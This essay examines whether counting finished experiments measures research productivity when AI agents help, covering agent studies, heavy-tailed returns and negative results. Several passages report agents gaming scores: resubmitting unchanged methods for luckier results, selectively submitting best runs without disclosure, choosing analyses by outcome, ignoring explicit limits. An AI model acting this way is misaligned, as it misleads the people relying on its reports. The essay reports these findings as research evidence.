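That choice also affects the trend. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed as the models improved, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not reflect improved ability alone. The figures understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid requests that tend to fail.

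A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as success. In OpenAI's first report in the series, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged outcomes only for tasks where it could establish what had happened. This excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and exploratory tasks are surely overrepresented among those. The report defines the "research intern" that OpenAI says it has built as a system for "well-defined research tasks" under human direction. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' text. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and some were probably supplying a criterion that the original request lacked.

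The figures may also be too low, because researchers may have given the agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam raises the agents' success rates to allow for this, but still finds that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long. He attributes the gap partly to the benchmarks, which leave out the messier part of real work because a machine must be able to score their tasks.

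Another cause of the gap is that benchmark times come from skilled programmers who are new to the code, whereas an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even if that accounted for a full factor of ten, agents would still do about three times worse in the laboratory than the benchmarks imply. This remaining threefold difference rests on extrapolation and on Naam's own corrections, so it is weak evidence about the exact size of the effect, but its direction is what we would expect if a missing specification makes work harder for agents.

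### The same model with and without a fixed score

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 test this more directly. Both used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, but only one gave the agents a score to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results on a common leaderboard.

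For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap their method closed on three to five benchmarks for the same fault. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 60% on another and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0. A method therefore had to help on every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

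The agents made steady progress on all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

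The conditions were unequal, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 that were scored. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would be too high by an average of about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. The unseen benchmark and a separate audit of the models' behaviour in conversation make luck an unlikely explanation for the main result, but the margin over the humans is uncertain.

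Two smaller findings are more informative about the first premise. The first is that when Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that an expert's starting point added little once the score was in place, but it doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents in all the runs had read the same literature. The second is that agents who optimised only one benchmark did not produce methods that generalised. Success depended on humans first choosing and validating several benchmarks that measured the same fault in different ways. Even then, agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

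In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Claude, additional credit for chips, and full web access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

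The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial plans were close to those of the original authors. The reviewers still clearly rejected both papers, with overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantive result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though they had days left and had spent less than half of their Claude credit.

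Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get regular reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an agent that saw a low score could try something else and find out within the hour whether it was better. An agent whose data is called unconvincing in a review still has to work out which data would be convincing, and that is part of the research.

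The missing score probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Both agents broke the limit on paper length, a very clear specification, and ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. The human standards also differed, since one experiment compared agents with ideas developed in a single day and the other with months of work. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they probably don't come from one model or its software. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

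A cleaner test would pose the same research question twice, once with a validated score and once without, and have the same experts grade both results. Until someone runs it, the two experiments support only the conclusion that a 2026 agent with a good score to improve can do useful research at a scale no human team could match. They provide little evidence about how the agent would handle a question that has no score.

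Chen and colleagues' result may not extend even across their own field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI systems safe consists of fuzzy tasks whose results people find hard to judge. It mainly warns that automated research on such tasks could look convincing and still contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A count of finished projects would include the flawed ones as successes.

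### Autoresearch as a borderline case

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, released in March 2026, is hard to classify as either work to a known specification or an open research question. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for a short fixed time, and measures the loss on text the model hasn't trained on. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else, with no human involved between attempts.

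Karpathy reports that an agent ran on his nanochat project for about two days, tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. The kept changes also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. Karpathy had already tuned this code by hand, and some of the changes corrected things he had overlooked.

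Kirgis and colleagues class autoresearch with the automatically verifiable tasks because its objective is fixed. They are right about the objective, but only about 3% of the attempts succeeded, a lower rate than Kohavi found even at Bing, and nobody could have listed the 20 useful changes beforehand. By March's distinction, the agent was exploring, though it stayed close to a recipe that already worked. It could not decide that the loss was the wrong thing to measure. Karpathy's check on the larger model, which was outside the loop, showed that the changes were worth having.

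Suppose the team of ten adds a loop like this to its usual work. In one quarter, its count of finished experiments could go from 40 to 740. The additional 700 would be real experiments with correctly recorded results, but they would all address the single question of what lowers this loss on this model. If the team also recorded which experiments had a fixed criterion and who had set it, a reader could at least see that the number of questions had gone up by one.

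## Rare large successes and misleading averages

The second premise of the analogy is that finished items are similar enough in value to count or average. This is roughly true for tickets like the export button. Hardly any ticket is worth as much as a hundred others, whereas some research ideas are. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. If the values of experiments are distributed like this, a team can double its useful work and see no improvement for several months, or see a large improvement without having changed anything.

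### The Pareto distribution

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes. If the smallest possible value is m, the chance that a value exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. A value at least a hundred times the minimum turns up once in a million draws when α = 3, but once in a thousand when α = 1.5.

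The formula also gives the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction p of items. Only a fraction p of values exceed m × p^(−1/α). Adding up everything above that point and dividing by the overall total gives

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1.5, the top tenth of items holds about 46% of the total value and the top hundredth about 22%. At α = 3, the shares are about 22% and 5%. If all items were equally valuable, the shares would be 10% and 1%.

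Averages of such values are unstable because they depend on whether a rare large value fell within the period. When the variance is finite, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the error takes four times as many. A Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less has infinite variance. At α = 1.5, the error shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many items. Our team of ten runs 40 experiments a quarter, so halving the error of a one-quarter average would take 320 experiments, or two years of data. By then the team's tools and questions would have changed, so the average would mix different kinds of work.

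A single result can also dominate a quarter. At α = 1.5, the average experiment is worth 3m, so a quarter with 40 experiments is worth 120m on average. In about one quarter out of 12, at least one experiment is worth half the average quarterly total or more. At α = 3, this happens in about one quarter out of 675. If a manager averages the last three quarters at α = 1.5, the result therefore depends largely on whether one of them contained such an experiment.

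### From 40 experiments to 80

Suppose AI tools let the team run 80 experiments a quarter instead of 40, and the additional experiments are as good as the first 40. The team's gain depends on how the results combine.

If the gains add up, the expected total doubles, however heavy the tail is. Gains add up when the team can use everything it finds, such as a better data filter and a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training).

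If the experiments test rival solutions to one problem, such as different positional encodings, the team uses only the best. The expected maximum of n Pareto draws grows roughly as n^(1/α), so doubling n multiplies it by 2^(1/α), which is about 1.59 at α = 1.5 and 1.26 at α = 3. The exponential distribution has a light tail, and its expected maximum is the mean multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum is 4.28 for 40 experiments and 4.97 for 80, so doubling the number of experiments multiplies the expected maximum by only 1.16. When only the best result matters, additional experiments are therefore worth more if the tail is heavy.

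These figures are expected values, and a single quarter can look very different. If only the best result counts, an old quarter with 40 experiments can beat a new one with 80 equally good experiments. Whatever the distribution of results, each of the 120 experiments is equally likely to be the best, so the best comes from the old quarter with probability 40/120. One comparison in three would therefore show a decline, even though the team is running twice as many experiments.

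A doubling can also go unnoticed when gains add up. The team should go from an average of two recipe changes a quarter to four. But if the changes arrive independently, a quarter at the new rate will still produce no more changes than a quarter at the old rate about 27% of the time. This calculation treats all changes as equally valuable. If their values are heavy-tailed, the total gain is even noisier.

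It is generous to assume that the additional experiments are as good as the first 40, since a team usually runs its most promising ideas first. The table shows how many times larger the expected gain becomes if each additional experiment is worth as much as one of the first 40, and if it is worth half as much.

| How results combine | Equally good | Worth half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Gains add up | 2.00 | 1.50 |
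| Only the best counts, α = 1.5 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Only the best counts, α = 3 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Only the best counts, exponential | 1.16 | 1.01 |

For the Pareto rows, the second column follows from (1 + 0.5^α)^(1/α). In every row the team has finished twice as many experiments, so a throughput chart would look the same.

The additional experiments can also have the same average value as the first 40 but no chance of a large success. If each one is worth exactly 3m, the average at α = 1.5, the expected total still doubles, but the additional experiments almost never beat the best of the first 40, which is worth about 31m on average. Small adjustments to settings that already work fit this description, and they are among the easiest experiments to hand to an agent. AI could also have the opposite effect if it makes long shots practical to try. The additional experiments would then fail more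 often but still be worth more than the first 40, and a count of experiments would understate the gain.

### Returns to invention and to training methods

Economists have found heavy tails in invention for decades. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared several samples of innovations and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the sample. If the returns followed a Pareto distribution, these shares would correspond to an α between about 1.5 and just above 1. Other skewed distributions could produce the same shares, so these values are only a rough guide. These are also financial returns, which may be more unequal than the scientific value of the same inventions.

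Scherer and Harhoff concluded that counting economic failures is the wrong way to judge a technology programme, because the few big successes matter most. They also found that supporting many projects doesn't remove the uncertainty, since even a large portfolio's returns vary considerably.

The closest evidence about machine learning concerns the compute needed to train language models. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which methods were responsible.

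They began with a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute each version took to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules (plans for how large the training steps should be) made almost no difference. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the saving from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. So even when a team can use everything it finds, the combined gain may be smaller than the separate tests suggest.

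These savings fell far short of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some methods save more as models grow. They trained three designs at a range of small sizes: an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components cut compute by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly, and the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

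A scale-dependent change saves a larger factor of compute when more compute goes into training. Gundlach and colleagues identified a second such change, to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. An influential 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put too much compute into model size. A 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, increased model size and data in equal proportion.

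By extrapolation to 2023 compute budgets, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer reduced the compute required by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculated each change's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold reduction counts twice as much as a tenfold one. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, and the Transformer alone for 72%.

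The exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's rates of improvement were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and one extrapolation method gives an even wider range. The two changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in all these tests. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers followed the earlier rule, which is unclear for many models.

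The study covers only methods that became well known, so we can learn little from it about the distribution of all experiments, most of which led to nothing. Two large successes are also far too few to estimate α. But they are good evidence that finished research items are not interchangeable, because even successful methods differed enormously in value.

A large success can also become more valuable after the project ends, and a better formula for averaging would not correct for this. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77 times at 2017 levels of compute, and it grew as budgets grew. Even if a manager had valued every finished project accurately in 2017, the value given to the Transformer would have been too low by 2023. A software feature can also become more valuable as a product gains users, but the product's other features usually do too. Larger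 compute budgets did not raise the value of every machine learning project in this way, since the new learning-rate schedules gave no greater advantage at large scale than at small.

Anson Ho, first author of the study behind the 22,000 figure, accepts in an opinion piece for Epoch AI's newsletter that scale dependence explains part of the measured progress, but he questions how much. The experiments used small amounts of compute, and the pattern might change at the scale the conclusion concerns, which is about five orders of magnitude larger. Models also improved in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, and Ho finds this easier to explain by better data. If he is right, the two changes account for less of the overall progress than 88% suggests.

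### Heavy tails in product experiments

Heavy tails also occur in software product testing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an early version of *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2019), analysed nearly 1,500 product tests at Bing. The typical test involved millions of users and found almost no effect, while a handful found large ones. For Bing's main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the estimated α was 1.15. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a similar estimate of 1.31 and cited evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay. If the second premise fails for research because of heavy tails, it also fails for this sort of software work.

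Bing's example also appears to support counting. The company has a limited number of users for testing, so it has to choose between a few large tests and many small ones. A small test is noisy, and only a very large effect stands out from the noise. Azevedo and colleagues showed that the better choice depends on whether α is above or below 3. Under their assumptions, including that the average idea does slight harm, the value of a small test with n users is roughly proportional to

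n^((α − 1)/2)

At α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/4, so a test with a quarter of the users keeps about 71% of the value, and four such tests are together worth about 2.8 times as much as one test with all the users. At α = 5 the exponent is 2, so a quarter-sized test keeps only a sixteenth of the value, and the company should run one large test instead. At α = 3 value is proportional to the number of users, so the two choices are equally good.

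This is because with a heavy tail, most of the value lies in effects so large that even a poor test detects them, while with a lighter tail, most of it lies in modest effects that a small test cannot separate from chance. Azevedo and colleagues calculated that running 20% more tests on the same number of users would raise Bing's expected gain by 18.5%. For measures of long-run use, they found a lighter tail, with an α of about 4, so large tests remain the better choice there.

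The objection is partly right, because a heavy tail alone doesn't make a count useless. If every additional test has the same chance of a large success and the gains add up, the count tracks the expected gain almost one for one, even though the result of any single quarter is mostly luck. Bing also has a few big winners, and the count would still work there, so having a few big winners in research isn't enough reason to reject the second premise.

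The better reason to reject it for research is that a small training run can be wrong on average, because it measures a method's effect at a scale where nobody intends to use it. In the model of Azevedo and colleagues, a product test with fewer users is less precise but still right on average. Repeating a small training run reduces the noise but not this error. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better. A team that ran hundreds of small experiments would reject such a method every time. The compute needed to avoid this is a separate constraint on research.

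Bing also measured value in the same unit in every test, so Azevedo and colleagues could compare the sizes of the effects instead of counting the winners. A research team can similarly compare changes by their effect on one model's loss, but it has no common unit for comparing a lower loss with, say, a better way of detecting deception.

One lesson from Bing does apply to counts of successful experiments. When effects are heavy-tailed, a small positive result is probably luck, while an extreme one is probably real. Azevedo and colleagues therefore recommend sharply reducing estimates of small effects and leaving outliers almost unchanged. They also calculated how strong the evidence should be before Bing adopts a change. If the burden of keeping the change cancels out a 0.01% gain in quality, its measured effect should be at least 2.39 standard errors above zero. If the burden is five times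 as large, the threshold is 3.61. Each addition to a training recipe brings a similar burden, since later experiments have to work around it. A tally of "ablations that helped" would include many results below such a threshold.

### Smooth progress across a whole laboratory

Indices of model capability rise fairly steadily from one release to the next, whereas one might expect a more uneven rise if progress came from rare breakthroughs. Perhaps progress comes from many modest gains instead, in which case the second premise would be close enough to true for a whole laboratory, even if it fails for a team of ten.

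Patel and Han (2026) offer some support for this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.51 and 1.24 times a year. The two gains were largely independent, so a laboratory could expect to get most of both.

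The yearly figures are averages over six years, and the individual steps were uneven. One of the later recipes did worse than the 2019 recipe at the largest budget tested, and a newer, more varied collection of text did much worse than its predecessor. Patel and Han suggest that noisy benchmarks explain the first result and that the second might reverse at larger scale. Each year's recipe also bundles many changes, so a 1.24-fold yearly gain could come from one good idea or from twenty small ones. Because the models were small, the experiment would have missed most of the benefit of any change that helps more at larger scale.

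The open-source chess engine Stockfish is a stronger example of steady accumulation. Its developers propose small patches and test them before adopting them, and each update comes with an estimate of how much it improved the engine's rating. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used the number of tests to measure research effort and estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This means that doubling the cumulative effort multiplies the engine's efficiency by 2^0.83, or about 1.8. Here a count of experiments tracks progress, with mildly diminishing returns. Stockfish has a single, fixed goal and an easily run test that measures it directly, which most machine learning research lacks. A count of experiments is most reliable for the parts of a laboratory's work that resemble Stockfish, such as tuning the speed of training code.

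For the rest of the laboratory, a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because totals get smoother with size alone. A laboratory with a hundred teams like ours would run 4,000 experiments a quarter. At α = 1.5, the relative error of its average would be about 4.6 times smaller than one team's, so its progress could look fairly steady even though most of the value came from a few results. With a finite variance, the error would be ten times smaller. This supports counting at the level of a large laboratory, as long as the quality of the experiments stays the same, but not for one team in one quarter.

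Measured algorithmic efficiency can also rise smoothly without any new ideas, because compute is growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers trained with increasing compute but the same methods, including mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model on each token. Measured against an LSTM, the series appears to become about 63% more efficient each year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. A developer that used the LSTM as its baseline could therefore report steady algorithmic progress even if its researchers had discovered nothing new.

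Estimates of the overall rate can also agree while describing different processes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, but argues that they describe three quite different processes. One concerns running models rather than training them, and the essay attributes that improvement mostly to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

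A laboratory could check whether its progress comes from many modest gains by recording the gain from every change it adopted over a year or two, then calculating what share of the total came from the top 5% of changes. If the gains followed a Pareto distribution with α = 3, that share would be about 14%. At α = 1.5, it would be about 37%. The laboratory would have to repeat the measurements as its models grew, since a scale-dependent change could look ordinary in the first year and later turn out to be the most valuable.

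## The value of negative results

The third premise of the analogy is that failed work is waste, but a failed experiment can leave a research team better off than before. If an engineer gives up on the export button after two weeks, the company has paid for two weeks of work and customers still can't export their invoices, though the engineer may have learned something about the code. In research, a negative result, the finding that a method doesn't work or doesn't help, may stop the team from spending a month of chip time on that method. The value of the result depends on what the team would have done without it.

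### A small pilot before a large run

Suppose a team is considering a large training run with a new method. The run costs 100 units and returns 600 if the method works and nothing if it doesn't. The team thinks the method has a 30% chance of working, so going straight to the run is worth

0.3 × 600 − 100 = 80

The team could first test the method in a pilot that costs 5. If the method works, the pilot is positive 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the pilot is still positive 10% of the time. Overall, 31% of pilots are positive (24% with methods that work and 7% with methods that don't) and 69% are negative. If the team cancels the run after a negative pilot, the plan is worth

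0.24 × 600 − 0.31 × 100 − 5 = 108

Economists call this gain of 28 the value of information. None of it comes from positive pilots, because the team would have gone ahead without a pilot. After a negative pilot, the chance that the method works is only 8.7%, and going ahead would lose about 48 on average. Since 69% of pilots are negative, avoiding that loss is worth 33 on average, or 28 after subtracting the pilot's cost.

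A count of adopted methods gives no credit for negative pilots, and it makes the better plan look worse. Out of 100 such ideas, a team without pilots gets 30 working methods, while a team with pilots gets 24 because it wrongly cancels six. Piloting is still the better plan because it requires 31 large runs instead of 100.

The example assumes the team is inclined to do the run, which breaks even when the method has a 1 in 6 chance of working. If the chance is only 10%, the team would drop the idea without a pilot, so a negative result only confirms that decision. The pilot is still worth 26, but all of the gain comes from positive results. Many ordinary ablations are probably long shots like this. For them, the third premise is closer to true, because a negative result is just an unavoidable part of searching for positive ones. The team still has to run these pilots, since it can't know beforehand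 which will be positive.

### When a negative result is worth nothing

The gain also depends on how often the pilot misses a method that works. The table varies this rate and keeps everything else in the example the same, including the 30% chance.

| Working methods the pilot detects | Pilots that are negative | Chance the method works after a negative | Gain from cancelling, per negative |
|---|---|---|---|
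| 95% | 64.5% | 2.3% | 86 |
| 80% | 69% | 8.7% | 48 |
| 60% | 75% | 16% | 4 |
| 50% | 78% | 19% | −15 |

If the pilot detects 58% of working methods, a negative leaves a 1 in 6 chance that the method works, and cancelling the run gains nothing. If it detects fewer, the team should do the run whatever the result, so the pilot wastes 5. Less sensitive pilots also produce more negatives, so a manager who counted negatives would see the number rise as their value fell.

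Uninformative negatives usually come from bugs, poor tuning or tests that are too small, and an identical repeat of the pilot would usually fail for the same reason. If pilots missed working methods only by chance, the team could repeat the pilot unchanged. In the original example, a second pilot after a first negative would then be worth another 21.

A bug can silently disable the new method, so that its results match the baseline. One safeguard is to run a method that is known to help through the same setup. If the pilot can't detect that method's benefit either, its negative results are little evidence that a new method doesn't work.

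In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent drew too broad a conclusion from a small test. It was asked to design a way to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables was built to handle. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this "a huge leap".

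Poor tuning is harder to notice. Every training method has settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. A new method tested with the old method's settings may fail because those settings don't suit it. New methods also look better than they are when researchers tune them carefully and compare them with a poorly tuned baseline.

### Claimed improvements that shrank on retesting

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared them at about 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase.

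Narang and colleagues checked whether their negative results were informative. They asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They had deliberately used the same hyperparameters for nearly every method, so poor tuning could also have caused the failures. To test this, they tuned one of the methods that had failed, the Universal Transformer. Only two of 25 configurations improved on its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the Universal Transformer's failure, but not for the other failures.

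Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer variants. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much its score varied by chance. At 1.2 billion parameters, six variants seemed to help, but only two still did after a correction for the number of tests. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds.

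Some of Zhao and colleagues' negative results are less informative. A combination of two common components was indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size but came first at the larger one, although that ranking is based on single runs. Another method, HyperConnections, did badly, but they could build only part of it into their shared code. Its inventors had reported success with the full version in a far larger model.

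The most thorough tuning was in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which compared the standard optimiser, AdamW, with ten alternatives, many of which were said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The models had between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on one to eight times the amount of data that Chinchilla recommends.

Wen and colleagues tuned the optimisers in three phases. In the first, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any value that clearly lowered the loss, until no change helped. They did this for every optimiser in six combinations of model size and data. In the second, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale, in six further combinations. In the third, they fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.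 A full search for AdamW at that size reached a loss within 0.003 of the loss from the formula's settings.

They then estimated how much data AdamW would need to reach each other optimizer's loss. The best optimizers, such as Muon, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

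The advantage may have shrunk partly because of poor tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used different rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow, and found that Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Both studies indicate that claims of doubled speed were exaggerated, but their results differ on whether the remaining gain survives at larger scale, and neither tested models close to the size of commercial ones. A company that dropped Muon because of the 1.1 figure might have been acting on an uninformative negative result.

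These retests produced hardly any new methods, so they would add almost nothing to a count of adopted methods. But they give a team that had planned to switch optimisers for a twofold speedup good reason to reconsider.

### Why most failures stay unpublished

A negative result can be worth as much to other teams as to the team that obtained it. In the example, a second team about to start the same run would save 48 on average by learning of the first team's negative pilot, but the second team usually doesn't hear about it.

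*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) measured how often abstracts mention positive and negative results in one field, the use of machine learning to solve equations from physics. Of 232 sampled abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. Researchers may just leave negative results out of their abstracts, so this doesn't prove that whole studies are missing. Still, the record is very one-sided for work in which most attempts fail.

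*Reproducibility* (2025) says negative results often go unpublished because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time, and they bring few citations. There are also few venues for them. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results in machine learning, mentions a NeurIPS workshop and a dedicated online journal that had seen little recent activity. Companies have another reason not to publish their failures, since doing so saves their competitors money.

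*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary studies reported positive results, but only 44% of Registered Reports did. Journals accept Registered Reports before anyone knows the outcome. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, which could explain part of the gap. The essay argues that failures are now worth publishing because a language model can search thousands of dull reports that no person would read. It also warns that models trained on today's literature inherit its bias toward positive results.

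Publication bias matters for measurement inside a company because counting papers or adopted methods leaves out the experiments that led to neither. Without knowing how many experiments were tried, nobody can judge how many of the successes were luck.

### More trials produce more false positives

Researchers often accept a 5% chance that a useless method will pass a test. If they test m useless methods independently, the chance that at least one passes is

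1 − 0.95^m

At a 5% significance threshold, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false positive as over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100. For the 19 variants that Zhao and colleagues tested, the chance is about 62%, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Suppose our team of ten tests 40 methods in a quarter, two of which work. Each test detects a working method 80% of the time and wrongly passes one that doesn't work 5% of the time. The team should expect 1.6 true successes and 1.9 false ones, so 54% of its apparent successes are false. If AI lets the team test 80 methods and the additional 40 are equally good, both numbers double and the false share stays the same. If none of the additional methods work, the team should still expect 1.6 true successes but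 now 3.9 false ones, which raises the false share to 71%. Its expected count of apparent successes rises from 3.5 to 5.5, even though it finds no more working methods.

The solution is to test the apparent successes again. With the same error rates, about 1.5 of the 5.5 would pass, and only about one in eight of those would be false. The other four retests would be negative. Under the third premise, these negative results count as waste, even though they keep nearly four useless changes out of the recipe.

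An agent's log in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) contains a small example of a useful negative result. The agent was choosing training data to make a model better at following instructions. The original model scored 0.473, and one of the agent's attempts appeared to reach 0.52, but the gain disappeared on the full test of 541 prompts. The agent then concluded that the problem was the training recipe, not the choice of data. The negative result was informative because it changed what the agent thought it should fix.

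*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents that analyse data can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, and that researchers should use agents to try to refute claims. The additional trials would then reduce false positives, but a team that worked this way would look less productive if its manager counted only successes.

### How AI agents report failed experiments

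Whether agents can be trusted with this work depends partly on how they report failures, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results were bad.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which other agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond the task. In their own analysis of papers by nine agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, so careless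 record-keeping may be a bigger problem than invention, at least on that benchmark.

In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents refused in one setting to choose an analysis based on its result, but in another setting they did this in up to 100% of their analyses. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave four agents financial data that contained no real effect. The agents claimed to have found a successful forecasting method in 16% to 44% of cases, compared with 8% for a conventional test that accounted for multiple comparisons. Telling the agents which significance level to use reduced false claims but made them miss more real effects.

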